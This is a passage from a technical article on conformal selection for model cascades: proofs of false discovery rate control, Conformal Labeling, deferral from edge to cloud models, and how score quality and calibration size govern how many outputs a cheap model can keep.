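Consider what happens to this ratio when the next input leaves the list. If that input's output is acceptable, the ratio doesn't change. If the output is bad, the input may be a calibration input or a new one. Exchangeability means that its score gives no clue as to which, so the probabilities depend only on how many of each remain. With probability $C/(V+C)$ it is a calibration input, and the ratio rises to $V/C$. With probability $V/(V+C)$ it is a new input, and the ratio falls to $(V-1)/(1+C)$. The expected value after the removal is

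$$\frac{C}{V+C}\cdot\frac{V}{C}+\frac{V}{V+C}\cdot\frac{V-1}{1+C}=\frac{V}{1+C},$$

which is the value before it. For example, if $V=2$ and $C=3$, the ratio is 0.5. It rises to 2/3 with probability 0.6 or falls to 1/4 with probability 0.4, and the average of these is again 0.5. If no bad calibration inputs remain, the next bad input must be a new one, so the ratio can only fall. A quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its current value is a supermartingale.

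The proof next needs the expected ratio at the start, when $V$ counts all the bad outputs among the $m$ new inputs and $C$ counts all those among the $n$ calibration inputs. *ACS* finds it by summing hypergeometric probabilities, but a symmetry argument is shorter. Suppose we group one new input with the $n$ calibration inputs and divide one unit equally among the members of this group whose outputs are bad. If the new input's output is bad, the group has $1+C$ bad outputs, so the new input's share is $1/(1+C)$. Otherwise its share is zero. The shares add up to one, or to zero if no output in the group is bad. By exchangeability, all $n+1$ members have the same expected share, which is therefore at most $1/(n+1)$. The starting ratio $V/(1+C)$ is the sum of these shares over the $m$ new inputs, so its expected value is at most $m/(n+1)$.

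The last step uses the optional stopping theorem. It implies that if a supermartingale runs for a limited number of steps, no stopping rule can raise its expected value above where it started, provided that the rule uses only what has already happened. The screening rule qualifies because it looks only at $C$ and $R$. The expected ratio at the stopping point is thus at most $m/(n+1)$, and

$$\mathrm{FDR} \le q\cdot\frac{n+1}{m}\cdot\frac{m}{n+1} = q.$$

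This bound can be very tight. Mary and Roquain show that, for fixed hypotheses, the FDR equals its upper limit when $q(n+1)/m$ is a whole number. In the batch of ten, this ratio is 0.1 × 100/10, or 1. If the inputs are independent draws and the cheap model gets 40% of them wrong, the FDR in that example is almost exactly 10%.

The proof requires only that the order of the list not depend on which of the remaining bad inputs are calibration inputs and which are new. The operator can therefore reorder the list during screening, as in adaptive conformal selection (ACS). At each step, the operator may look at the full record of every input already removed, the labels of all the acceptable calibration inputs, and the features of everything still in the list. In a cascade, the new inputs that screening removes go to the expensive model anyway, and Gui and colleagues show that the operator can use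 the resulting labels to retrain the score before continuing. But the guarantee does not apply if the operator runs the whole procedure with several scores and picks the one that keeps the most inputs.

### Why shared calibration data do no harm

Benjamini and Hochberg's original proof doesn't cover p-values that share calibration data. If the calibration set happens to contain few high-scoring bad outputs, every p-value in the batch will be too small.

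Mary and Roquain consider two simple remedies and reject both because they lose too much power. One gives each new input its own part of the calibration data. In the batch of ten, each part would have nine inputs, so no p-value could be below 0.10, and BH would keep either all ten inputs or none. The other remedy, the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, works under any form of dependence. It divides $q$ by $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/m$, which is about 2.93 for ten inputs. With that correction, BH would keep nothing in the example.

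Neither remedy is necessary, because the screening proof does not require the p-values to be independent. It compares the bad new inputs with the bad calibration inputs above a common cutoff. An unlucky calibration set can still push the FDP of a batch above the target, because the FDR is an average over calibration sets.

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) reached the same conclusion in a different way in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*. They studied outlier detection, where the calibration data are all normal cases and the null hypothesis is that a new case is also normal. They proved that the p-values have positive regression dependence, meaning that as the p-value of a true null hypothesis rises, the others become no less likely to be large. Angelopoulos and colleagues also rely on this property for outlier detection in their textbook.

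*The Randomized BH Procedure* (2026) contains a short proof of this property. The proof pools the calibration scores with the score of one null case and holds the pooled values fixed. Suppose the pool is 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, and another new case scores 0.5. If the null case has the 0.9, its p-value is 1/4, the calibration scores are 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, and the other case's p-value is 2/4. If the null case has the 0.2, its p-value is 1, the calibration scores are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the other case's p-value is 3/4. A lower-ranked null case leaves higher scores in the calibration set, which makes the other p-values larger.

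Benjamini and Yekutieli proved in 2001 that BH controls the FDR under this kind of dependence. Roughly, when a lenient calibration set gives a bad input a small p-value, it tends to give the other inputs small p-values too. BH then keeps more inputs, so one mistake is a smaller share of those kept. Jin and Candès extended the result to random hypotheses. For each input in turn, they replaced its p-value with the one it would have if its label were known, and showed that the resulting p-values have the required dependence.

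Other tests are more sensitive to dependence between p-values. Fisher's combination test adds up the logarithms of all the p-values to judge whether a batch contains any outliers. Bates and colleagues show that any two null p-values have a correlation of $1/(n+2)$, where $n$ is the number of calibration cases, so the correlation is under 1% with 99 cases. These small correlations accumulate in a sum. When the batch is three times the size of a large calibration set, a Fisher test at the 5% level raises a false alarm 20.5% of the time. An operator therefore can't assume that another way of combining conformal p-values will work just because BH does.

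### Conformal Labeling as the same rule

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Labeling with False Discovery Rate Control*, present Conformal Labeling with a p-value that looks different. They discard the calibration inputs that the cheap model labeled correctly and rank each new input only against the $n_0$ that it labeled incorrectly. Leaving ties aside, the p-value is

$$\hat p_j = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{bad calibration inputs } i \text{ with } s_i \ge s_j\}}{n_0+1}.$$

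This p-value does satisfy the usual conditional statement, because it compares a bad new input only with other bad inputs. Huang and colleagues then use a more generous limit than BH and keep the inputs up to the last $i$ for which

$$\hat p_{(i)} \le \frac{iq}{m}\cdot\frac{n+1}{n_0+1}.$$

Multiplying both sides by $(n_0+1)/(n+1)$ turns the left side into the p-value of Conformal Alignment and the right side into the ordinary BH limit. The two methods therefore keep the same inputs.

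If 39 of the 99 calibration inputs in the earlier example are bad, the ten p-values are 0.025, 0.025, 0.05, 0.05, 0.075, 0.10, 0.175, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.475, and the limits rise in steps of 0.025. The seventh p-value equals its limit of 0.175 and the last three exceed theirs, so the method again keeps seven inputs. Ordinary BH, which omits the rescaling, has limits that rise in steps of 0.01 and would keep none of the ten.

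The factor $(n_0+1)/(n+1)$ in effect estimates the cheap model's error rate. Some refinements of BH estimate the share of true null hypotheses from the p-values in the batch and use it to relax the limits. Conformal Labeling instead estimates this share from the calibration labels.

For independent draws and a cheap model with error rate $\pi$, Huang and colleagues state a slightly stronger bound:

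$$\mathrm{FDR} \le \left[1-(1-\pi)^{n+1}\right]q.$$

The improvement is negligible unless errors are rare. With 99 calibration inputs and a 10% target, the bound is about 6.3% if the cheap model is wrong on 1% of inputs, and almost exactly 10% if it is wrong on 10%.

The bound is correct, but their proof has a gap. It assumes that knowing the number of kept inputs does not make a bad input's p-value more likely to be small. This is false for a batch of one bad input, because if the procedure kept one input, that input's p-value must have met the limit. The screening proof closes the gap. The equal shares in its starting step add up to one only if at least one of the $n+1$ inputs is bad, which has probability $1-(1-\pi)^{n+1}$. Including this probability gives the stronger bound.

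### Ties and random tie-breaking

Ties are common when the score is coarse, such as a confidence figure rounded to two decimals. The formula at the start of this section handles them safely because it counts every tied bad calibration input against the new one. Tied new inputs then have the same p-value, so BH keeps all of them or none. The screening proof still holds if the process removes tied inputs as a group and checks the estimate only between groups.

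This loses some power, so Jin and Candès, and Huang and colleagues, use random tie-breaking. For each new input, they draw a random number $U$ between 0 and 1. If $a$ bad calibration inputs score strictly higher and $e$ score the same, the numerator becomes $a + (e+1)U$ instead of $a + e + 1$. The p-value is then always a little smaller, even without ties. It can also fall below $1/(n+1)$, so BH can sometimes keep inputs when the ordinary p-values are too coarse for it to keep any.

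Deng and Fu prove that BH still controls the FDR with these p-values, even when there are ties, if each input gets its own independent draw. They assume fixed hypotheses, but their result applies to a cascade with independent inputs once the labels are held fixed. Under those conditions, it also applies to the randomized form of Conformal Labeling.

With independent draws, if no bad calibration input separates two new inputs, the one with the lower score may get the smaller p-value, and BH may keep it while deferring the higher-scoring one. Sorting the draws so that higher scores get smaller numbers prevents this, but Deng and Fu show that it breaks the guarantee. One of their examples has a single calibration score and one null score, both uniform between 0 and 1, and one genuine discovery with a score just above 0.5. With sorted draws, the null case has a p-value of 0.05 or less about 6.1%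 of the time. In larger simulations, sorting pushed the FDR above its target.

Randomizing afterward from stored p-values can also fail, because a stored p-value doesn't record how many of the counted calibration inputs were ties. In an example with three calibration cases and three possible scores, Deng and Fu found that p-values randomized this way were at or below 0.75 with probability 0.763. A system that uses random tie-breaking should therefore store the scores. It should also draw the random numbers only once per batch, because redrawing until more inputs qualify makes the p-values invalid. Deng and Fu caution that randomization is generally no substitute for a larger calibration set, because it adds no information about how bad outputs score.

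## Deferring from an edge model to a cloud model

An edge model runs on or near a user's device. It answers quickly and without sending data far over a network, but it has to be small. A larger cloud model, which runs in a data center, can take the inputs that the edge model handles badly. Huang and colleagues, a different team from the one behind Conformal Labeling, use conformal selection to decide which inputs to send to the cloud. In their design, both models return prediction sets instead of single answers, and the cloud model's probabilities determine whether the edge model's set is acceptable.

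Prediction sets are useful when a person will act on several possibilities. In Huang and colleagues' medical example, a set lists the diagnoses that a doctor should follow up. The doctor needs the set to be reliable for this particular patient. Statisticians call this conditional coverage, which means that for every input, the set contains the true label with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Split conformal prediction reaches that level only on average over all inputs. Without assumptions about the data, no method can reach it for every input unless its sets are too large to be useful. Past data can't confirm conditional coverage either, because each past scan comes with one diagnosis, not the probability of every possible diagnosis. Huang and colleagues therefore use the cloud model's probabilities in place of the true ones.

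### Coverage measured by the cloud model

Write $\Gamma(x)$ for the edge model's prediction set on input $x$, and $p^*(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the cloud model gives to label $y$. The cloud probability of the edge set is the sum over its labels:

$$C(x) = \sum_{y \in \Gamma(x)} p^*(y \mid x).$$

The set is acceptable if $C(x) \ge 1-\alpha$, and the null hypothesis for the input is that $C(x) < 1-\alpha$. A second level, $\delta$, limits the FDR, which here is the expected share of kept inputs whose sets are not acceptable.

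It is easy to confuse the two levels. Suppose $1-\alpha$ is 80% and a question has four possible answers.

| Answer | Edge probability | Cloud probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 60% |
| B | 15% | 15% |
| C | 10% | 20% |
| D | 5% | 5% |

If the edge model returns the smallest set of answers to which it assigns at least 80% probability, it returns A and B, with a total of 85%. The cloud model assigns A and B only 75%, so the set is unacceptable. The cloud model's own set would be A and C, which total exactly 80%.

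The level $\delta$ limits the average share of kept inputs whose sets fall short. It does not affect whether a particular set falls short. If a cascade keeps 50 inputs in every batch and $\delta$ is 10%, then on average at most five of the 50 may have sets that fall short. Each of these sets counts equally toward the limit, whether its cloud probability is 75% or 5%.

The risk of relying on the kept sets depends on both $\alpha$ and $\delta$. In the worst case, a share $\delta$ of the kept sets has almost no cloud probability and the rest barely reach the required $1-\alpha$, so the average cloud probability is about $(1-\alpha)(1-\delta)$. With $\alpha$ at 20% and $\delta$ at 25%, a combination that Huang and colleagues tested, this average is 60%. Lowering $\delta$ to 5% raises it to 76%.

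Huang and colleagues state their target as an average satisfaction rate of at least $1-\delta$, so a 75% target means $\delta$ is 25%. This target matches the FDR limit only if a batch that keeps nothing counts as fully satisfied, but their formula gives such a batch a rate of zero.

### The offline and online phases

Before deployment, the operator collects past inputs and runs the edge model on each of them to get its set. The operator then queries the cloud model and adds up its probabilities for the labels in that set. This gives $C(x)$ for every past input without human labeling. Huang and colleagues used 200 of these inputs to train a predictor of $C(x)$ and another 500 as calibration data for selection. They call the 500 the validation set because they reserve "calibration" for a separate group of inputs that some kinds of edge set require.

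The predictor was a set of boosted decision trees whose only input was the probability that the edge model assigns to its own set (0.85 in the example above). It therefore treats inputs with the same edge probability alike, whatever their subject or difficulty. As with any score in conformal selection, a poor predictor leads to more deferral but does not break the guarantee.

During deployment, the edge device computes a set and a score for each input in a new batch. It then applies the screening rule from the previous section to these inputs and the stored validation inputs, with $\delta$ as the target. The cloud model receives only the deferred inputs. For each one, it returns the smallest set to which it assigns probability at least $1-\alpha$. This set is acceptable by definition.

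Suppose a batch has 100 inputs, $\delta$ is 25%, and screening has reached the point where 50 new inputs remain. If $F$ of the remaining validation inputs have sets that fall short, the estimated FDP is

$$\frac{100}{501}\cdot\frac{1+F}{50}.$$

This is at most 25% if $F$ is 61 or less. About 250 of the 500 validation inputs should remain at this point, so the rule stops if fewer than about a quarter of their sets fall short.

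A cascade that keeps 40 inputs per batch of 100 would need 18 batches to save as many queries as the 700 made offline. The device also has to collect a full batch before it can decide about any input in it, which loses some of the speed that makes edge models attractive. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (Huang, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes the same design, lists deciding about one input at a time as an open problem.

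### Three kinds of edge set

The FDR guarantee holds however the edge model builds its sets, because the test concerns only the cloud probability of the finished set. The method of construction does affect how often sets pass the test and how large they are, and Huang and colleagues compared three methods.

The highest-mass set, used in the example, adds labels from most to least probable under the edge model until their total probability reaches $1-\alpha$. It requires no extra data, but its quality depends on whether the edge model's probabilities are realistic. An overconfident model puts nearly all its probability on one label, so the set is too small and its total probability under the cloud model is often below $1-\alpha$. An underconfident model spreads its probability widely, so its sets are larger than necessary.

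The conformal set corrects for this with split conformal prediction, using 500 further inputs with known labels. The misfit of a label is the negative logarithm of its edge probability, so a limit on the misfit is also a minimum edge probability. If that minimum is 8%, the set for the example question is A, B and C. The cloud model gives these answers a combined probability of 95%, so the edge set is now acceptable, though it contains three answers and the cloud model's set contains two. Because the limit is the same for every input, some types of input can still get sets that are too small.

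A localized conformal set adjusts the limit to the input. The procedure picks a random point near the new input, weights each of the 500 inputs by how close it is to that point, and finds the limit from the weighted misfits. A bandwidth parameter sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. With a wide bandwidth, all the weights are nearly equal and the result is an ordinary conformal set. A narrow bandwidth relies on a few close neighbors, which can improve coverage for unusual inputs but makes the sets larger, partly because the calculation also includes the new input itself, with an infinite misfit as a precaution. When few neighbors carry weight, the new input's share of the total weight grows, and if that share exceeds $\alpha$, the limit is infinite and the set contains every label.

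When the edge model returns larger sets, they are more likely to pass the cloud model's test, so the cascade defers fewer inputs. An edge model that always returned every label would never need the cloud, but its output would be worthless. Huang and colleagues therefore report set size alongside the deferral rate. Their measure, normalized inefficiency, is the size of the returned set divided by the size of the cloud model's set, averaged over the batch. Deferred inputs count as 1, which pulls the average toward 1. If a cascade defers half its inputs and has a normalized inefficiency of 1.2, the sets it keeps are on average 1.4 times the size of the cloud model's.

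An operator can also trade set size against deferral, without changing the type of set, by building the edge sets at a different level from the one used to test them. In the example, a highest-mass set built at 90% would contain A, B and C and would pass the 80% test.

### Results on images, radio signals and telecom questions

Huang and colleagues tested the design on three tasks. They averaged each result over 200 random splits of the data, each with 500 validation inputs and a batch of 100 new ones. The required cloud probability was 80%, and the target satisfaction rate ranged from 60% to 95%.

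Huang and colleagues compared their method with a confidence cutoff, which kept an input if the edge model's highest label probability was at least $1-\delta$. For a 75% target, the cutoff was 0.75. They describe this as the typical choice, but it need not achieve the target. The cutoff applies to the edge model's confidence in a single label, while the target is the share of kept sets that must pass a test based on cloud probabilities.

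| Task | Edge model | Cloud model | Edge model's confidence | Fixed cutoff | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 100 classes | Standard image network | Bayesian version of the same network | Much too high | Missed the target | Met it |
| Radio signals, 24 classes | Network with about 15,000 parameters | Network with about 277,000 parameters | Out of line with its accuracy | Missed the target | Met it |
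| Telecom questions, 4 options | Qwen2-1.5B | Qwen2-7B | Slightly too low | Met the target | Met it |

The photographs came from CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small images. The cloud model had the advantage of Bayesian training, which accounts for uncertainty about the network's weights. Its confidence closely matched its accuracy, while the edge model was far too confident. A fixed cutoff works poorly with an overconfident model because many bad sets pass it.

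Huang and colleagues also ran the edge model on the photographs without any deferral. Localized conformal sets with a narrow bandwidth did best: 71% passed when both the construction and the test used a 70% level, and 79% passed when both used a 90% level. Highest-mass sets passed less often as the level rose. An overconfident model gives its first choice so much probability that the set may contain only that label at either level, even though the test is harder at the higher one. For the cascade experiments, they chose a wider bandwidth to keep the localized sets from growing too large.

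With deferral, highest-mass sets were the smallest, followed by conformal sets and then localized sets. As expected, the smaller kinds of set led to more deferral. Raising the target satisfaction rate increased deferral for all three and brought the average set size closer to the cloud model's.

In the radio task, the models had to identify how a transmitter had encoded a signal. Huang and colleagues used only recordings in which the noise was as strong as the signal. The results followed the same pattern as those for the photographs, including how the three kinds of set ranked.

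The telecom task used the four-option questions from *TeleQnA* (2023), a 10,000-question test of telecommunications knowledge. The edge and cloud models were language models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Here the edge model was slightly underconfident, so a fixed cutoff met the target but sent many questions to the cloud that the edge model could have handled. At a 75% target, the new rule reduced the deferral rate by about 60%, and its sets were about 20% larger by the normalized measure. Conformal and highest-mass sets performed about equally well, since there was little miscalibration to correct.

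This is the most favorable result for the new rule, but part of the saving comes from accepting less specific answers. Huang and colleagues estimated both models' probabilities by sampling ten answers to each question, so every probability is a multiple of 0.1. An answer clears a cutoff of 0.75 only if at least eight of the edge model's ten samples agree on it. The highest-mass set at the 80% level then contains only that answer. The new rule can also keep a question on which the edge model is split. If five of its ten answers are A and five are B, the set is A and B, with an edge probability of 1. The predictor gives this question the same score as one on which all ten answers agree.

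A two-item set may be almost as useful as a single answer to a doctor with a list of diagnoses to check, but it is much less useful to someone who needs to know which of four options is right. Dou and colleagues built their cascade for the second case, and by default it keeps only single-answer sets. A looser setting also keeps small sets but returns only the best-scoring answer in each, which reduces deferral but also lowers correctness somewhat. An operator could similarly restrict the edge model in the edge-cloud design to single-answer sets. The FDR guarantee would still hold, but the cascade would probably defer more inputs.

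Sampling also makes the telecom verdicts noisy. A set passed if it contained at least eight of the cloud model's ten sampled answers. If the cloud model's actual probability for a set is 70%, the set still passes about 38% of the time, and a set at 90% fails about 7% of the time. The guarantee holds for these sampled verdicts, but not exactly for the cloud model's underlying probabilities. The edge probabilities are also coarse. For highest-mass sets at the 80% level, they can only be 0.8, 0.9 or 1, so the predictor gives the questions at most three distinct scores.

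The experiments are stronger evidence that the rule meets its target than that it beats a well-chosen cutoff. Huang and colleagues used 700 inputs with known cloud probabilities to set their rule, but none to set the fixed cutoff. An operator could use the same inputs to tune the cutoff, and they did not compare their rule with one tuned this way. Their rule is itself a threshold on one measure of the edge model's confidence, so much of its advantage probably comes from setting the threshold with data. A tuned cutoff would still lack the formal FDR guarantee. The random splits also made the validation and test inputs exchangeable, so the experiments did not test how the rule performs when new inputs differ from past ones.

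Huang's thesis, dated May 2026, presents the same procedure, with the same results for the photographs and the telecom questions. It leaves out the radio task, which appears in the paper's latest revision. That revision cites work from July 2026, so it is later than the thesis.

### Consistency with the cloud model and correctness

The guarantee limits how often the edge model's sets disagree with the cloud model's probabilities. Huang and colleagues call this cloud-consistency and assume that the cloud model is reliable. This assumption is a reasonable approximation for the photographs and radio signals, where the cloud model's confidence closely tracked its accuracy. When such a model is 80% confident, it is right about 80% of the time, so a set to which it assigns high probability will usually contain the true label.

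The telecom questions are a harder case. In *Reliable LLM-Based Edge-Cloud-Expert Cascades for Telecom Knowledge Systems*, Hou, Park and colleagues (2025) scored the same 7-billion-parameter model against the correct answers and found an error rate of about 30%. The satisfaction rate on these questions could therefore be 75% while the share of sets that contain the right answer is considerably lower, particularly if the two models make the same mistakes.

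An operator who has correct answers for past inputs can test for correctness directly. The null hypothesis would be that the edge set does not contain the true label, and the same procedure would limit the expected share of kept sets that miss the true label. This test would not measure coverage for each input, because a single true label shows only whether the set contained the label that one time. The telecom questions already have an answer key, so a direct test would have been possible there.

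The models in these experiments are also small, and the one used for telecom, Qwen2, is old, dating from 2024. Middle East AI News' *Khalifa University built AI model tops global telco leaderboard* (2026) reports an average of 89.6% across telecom tests for an open model with 27 billion parameters. A stronger cloud model would bring cloud-consistency closer to correctness, but size alone may not be enough. *TeleCom-Bench* (2026) tested eight larger general-purpose models, including Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and they scored only 60% to 70% on basic telecom theory. It is not yet known how much deferral the new rule would avoid with current models, because that depends on how often a current edge model's sets would be consistent with a current cloud model.

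A lower deferral rate does not always mean less computation. Hou and colleagues assume that the computation for a call is proportional to the model's number of parameters, which gives 1.5 units for the edge model and 7 for the cloud model. Ten samples from the edge model then take 15 units, over twice as much as one answer from the cloud model. If one cloud answer per question is enough, sending every question to the cloud model uses less computation than the cascade. If the cloud model also has to produce ten samples to build its set, each deferred question takes 70 units there, and the cascade saves computation once the edge model keeps more than 15/70, or about 21%, of the questions. An operator with access to the model's internals can avoid repeated sampling. In one version of their cascade, Hou and colleagues read the probability of each option directly from the model's output, which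 takes a single call.

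## How many inputs the cheap model can keep

A cascade that meets its FDR target is worth running only if it also has enough power, which is the expected share of acceptable outputs that the procedure keeps. Power depends on how often the cheap model is right, how well the score separates good outputs from bad ones, and how much calibration data the operator has.

### Accuracy and separation

Accuracy sets a ceiling on the share of inputs a cascade can keep. Suppose the cheap model gets a share $\pi$ of inputs wrong and the target is $q$. A perfect score would rank every good output above every bad one, and the procedure could then keep all the good outputs plus as many bad ones as the target allows. In a large batch, the kept share is therefore at most about

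$$\frac{1-\pi}{1-q},$$

or the whole batch if $\pi$ is no larger than $q$. A model that is right on 60% of inputs can keep about 63% of them at a 5% target.

Real scores are imperfect. Let $G$ be the share of good outputs that score above some cutoff, and $B$ the share of bad outputs that do. In a large batch, the FDP above the cutoff is about $\pi B/(\pi B + (1-\pi)G)$, which is at most $q$ when

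$$\frac{G}{B} \ge \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

The table shows how many times as likely a good output must be to clear the cutoff as a bad one.

| Cheap model's error rate | 5% target | 10% target |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 | 1 |
| 25% | 6.3 | 3 |
| 50% | 19 | 9 |
| 90% | 171 | 81 |

Conformal selection in effect lowers the cutoff as far as this condition permits, and the power is the value of $G$ at that cutoff. Gui and colleagues prove that the power of Conformal Alignment approaches this value as the calibration set and the batch grow. A more accurate cheap model produces more good outputs, and it also allows a lower cutoff, so the procedure keeps a larger share of those outputs.

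### The smallest possible kept set

The minimum that Deng and Fu describe for a kept set also limits power. Without random tie-breaking, no p-value can be below $1/(n+1)$, and BH requires the $k$-th smallest to be at most $kq/m$, so any kept set must satisfy

$$k \ge \frac{m}{q(n+1)}.$$

With 500 calibration inputs and a 5% target, the procedure must keep at least 4 inputs in a batch of 100, or 400 in a batch of 10,000, if it keeps any. This minimum is about 4% of the batch. If $C$ bad calibration inputs score above the cutoff, the minimum is $1+C$ times as large, so each one adds about another 4% of the batch. A procedure that keeps 40% of the batch can therefore have at most nine bad calibration inputs above its cutoff.

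If $q(n+1)$ is less than 1, the minimum is larger than the batch size, so the procedure can never keep anything. A 5% target therefore requires at least 19 calibration inputs, and with exactly 19 the procedure keeps either the whole batch or nothing.

The minimum size of a kept set matters most when good outputs are rare. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift*, considers a batch of 2,000 cases with a 10% FDR target and 199 calibration cases, all of them bad. Any kept set must contain at least 100 cases, so if only 40 cases in the batch are good, at least 60% of any kept set is bad. The procedure can hold its FDR to 10% only by keeping nothing most of the time, and by Choi's bound its power is at most about 16%, however good the score is.

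The formula also gives the amount of calibration data an operator needs. Keeping 40% of inputs at a 5% target requires $n+1$ to be at least $1/(0.05 \times 0.4)$, or 50. Keeping 1% requires at least 2,000. Mary and Roquain studied calibration sets made up only of null cases and found that a number of this order is also enough for good power, compared with a BH procedure that uses the exact distribution of null scores. In simulations where much of the batch was easy to detect, 5 or 10 calibration cases were enough to match that procedure, whatever the batch size.

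### What makes a good score

The best score ranks inputs by the probability that the cheap model's output is acceptable. Suppose the target is 10% and the operator knows each input's chance $r$ of a bad output. Keeping inputs with $r$ below 10% leaves some of the error allowance unused, which makes room for inputs with $r$ above 10%. For example, ten inputs with $r$ = 2% leave 0.8 errors of the allowance unused. The operator could then add eight inputs with $r$ = 20%, which yield 6.4 good outputs on average, or two with $r$ = 50%, which yield one. It is therefore always best to add the remaining input with the lowest $r$.

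Huang and colleagues, who developed Conformal Labeling, prove that this ranking maximizes their method's power in large samples. In *Revamping Conformal Selection With Optimal Power*, Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025) derive the same ranking from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which gives the most powerful test of one distribution against another. They rank each input by how common its features are among bad cases relative to good ones. This ratio rises with the odds that the output is bad, so the order is the same.

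The p-values depend only on the order of the scores, so a model that reports 99% whenever it should report 80%, and 90% whenever it should report 60%, loses no power. It does lose power if the same reported confidence corresponds to different accuracy on different kinds of input. If answers reported at 90% are correct 95% of the time on geography questions but 60% of the time on arithmetic, the score ranks the less reliable arithmetic answers alongside the geography answers. A predictor trained on reference labels can correct this if its features include the subject of the question.

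Huang and colleagues compared three scores for an image classifier on ImageNet. The highest class probability and DOCTOR, a score based on all the class probabilities, both separated right labels from wrong ones well and gave high power. The energy score separated them poorly and gave low power. This may be because it sums the exponentials of the classifier's raw outputs, so it can be high when two classes are both strong candidates.

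When the criterion is a minimum value for a numerical outcome, the predicted outcome can be a worse score for ranking cases than the probability of passing. Suppose the outcome must exceed 10 and prediction errors are normally distributed. A case with a prediction of 12 and a standard deviation of 4 has a 69% chance of passing, while one with a prediction of 11 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has a 98% chance. Ranking by prediction puts the first case ahead, although it is less likely to pass. If the errors have the same distribution for every case, both scores give the same ranking.

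The "clipped" score that Jin and Candès recommend for such outcomes increases power in a different way, by never counting acceptable calibration cases against a new one. Suppose the required value is 10 and a new case has a prediction of 12, a margin of 2. If a calibration case had a prediction of 15 and an outcome of 11, it fell 4 short of its prediction. Because this shortfall exceeds the new case's margin, the unclipped score counts the calibration case against the new one, even though its outcome was acceptable. Bai and Jin (2024) note in *Optimized Conformal Selection* that an operator can convert any score of this type into a clipped one with higher power if the required values for the calibration cases are known.

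For a yes-or-no criterion, the gain comes from adjusting for the cheap model's error rate, which Conformal Labeling also does. Choi gives an example with a 10% target and 999 calibration cases, 199 of them bad. In that example, the adjustment has the same effect as raising the target to 50% in an ordinary BH procedure that ranks new inputs only against the bad cases. Without the adjustment, that procedure would hold the FDR to about 2% if a fifth of new outputs were also bad, but it would defer many good outputs. On MATH-500 at a 5% target, Conformal Labeling kept 95.27% of the correct answers from a small Qwen3 reasoning model, while the best other selection procedure that Huang and colleagues tested kept 43.08%.

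### How much Conformal Labeling kept

Huang and colleagues tested Conformal Labeling on images, short texts and exam questions. In the experiments with a 10% target, they used a random tenth of each dataset for calibration and averaged the results over 1,000 random splits. The score was the model's probability for its chosen answer.

| Task | Model | Errors if the model labels everything | Share of dataset kept | Power |
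|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | ResNet-34 | 26.71% | 58.67% | About 80% |
| MMLU exam questions | Qwen3-32B | About 21% | 65.22% | 82.96% |
| Misinformation | A language model | About 24% | 5.81% | About 8% |
| Misinformation | Another language model | About 24% | 37.48% | About 49% |

The approximate power figures and the error rate for MMLU were calculated from the other numbers by assuming that the FDR was close to 10%. The kept shares are fractions of the whole dataset, including the tenth used for calibration. ResNet-34 kept its labels for about 65% of the new inputs. With a perfect score, it could have kept at most about 81%.

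The misinformation task shows how much the share of inputs a cheap model can keep depends on the score. The two language models had similar error rates, so each could keep at most about 84% of new inputs. For both, right labels had to be about 2.8 times as likely as wrong ones to clear the cutoff. One model's probabilities met this requirement for about half of its right labels, and the other's for only about one in twelve. Comparing the models by accuracy alone would have shown almost no difference.

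When the score was equally informative, how many answers a model kept depended on its accuracy. Huang and colleagues ran Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters on MMLU and on MMLU-Pro, a harder exam. The larger models had higher power and kept more answers on both exams, and every model did better on MMLU.

The amount of calibration data mattered less. Raising the calibration share from 5% to 10% of MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, made the results vary less from split to split, and raising it to 20% made little further difference. But MedMCQA is large, so even 5% of it is far more than the minimum-set formula requires.

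### The earlier results of Conformal Alignment

Gui and colleagues tested the same selection rule in 2024 on free-text answers, where a model has no single probability for its answer. They used 8,000 TriviaQA questions and two now very old language models, OPT-13B and LLaMA-2-13B-chat. By their similarity criterion, OPT was wrong on about half the questions and LLaMA-2 on about a quarter. At a 5% target, the procedure kept almost none of OPT's answers but about half of LLaMA-2's acceptable ones. By the calculation above, OPT's good answers had to be 19 times as likely as its bad ones to clear the cutoff, while LLaMA-2's had to be only about six times as likely.

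To build the score, Gui and colleagues had each model answer every question 20 times. They computed several features and trained a logistic regression to combine them:

- The model's own estimate of the probability that its answer was correct.
- The number of distinct meanings among the 20 answers, as judged by a separate language model, and the entropy of those meanings.
- Several measures of how similar the answers were to one another, based either on shared words or on whether one answer implied or contradicted another.

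They also tried each feature alone. For OPT, the best were two similarity measures based on shared words, and the worst were the model's own estimate and the number of distinct meanings. The ranking for LLaMA-2 was similar. Word overlap may have done well partly because the criterion for an acceptable answer also measured it.

The models' own estimates did even worse with a fixed cutoff. For a 5% error target, Gui and colleagues kept every answer whose estimated probability of being correct was at least 95%, and they set the cutoffs for other targets the same way. The error rate exceeded the target because the models were overconfident. This rule also had less power than Conformal Alignment despite making more errors, so the estimates also ranked answers poorly. Conformal selection corrects for overconfidence but cannot repair a poor ranking. These findings concern models from 2022 and 2023,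 so an operator should test a current model's estimates before ruling them out.

For chest X-ray reports, Gui and colleagues fine-tuned a small vision-language model, which could not estimate its own correctness. Features based on shared words were again the most useful, and those based on implication and contradiction were slightly worse. Power was lower than for trivia, which they attribute to the harder task and limited fine-tuning data.

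The trivia experiments used 100, 500 or 2,000 labels, reserved 30% of them for calibration, and applied the procedure to a batch of 500 new questions. As in the X-ray task, a few hundred labels were enough for fairly high power. More labels improved power slightly, mostly at strict targets, and made the results less variable. The minimum-set formula may explain why strict targets benefited most. With 100 labels, 30 are for calibration, so at a 5% target the procedure must keep either at least 323 of the 500 questions or none. The minimum falls to 67 with 500 labels and to 17 with 2,000.

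Using more labels for training improves the score but leaves fewer for calibration. Gui and colleagues recommend using 30% to 50% of the labels to train the predictor and about 20% to tune the features, which leaves 30% to 50% for calibration.

### Choosing the score without losing the guarantee

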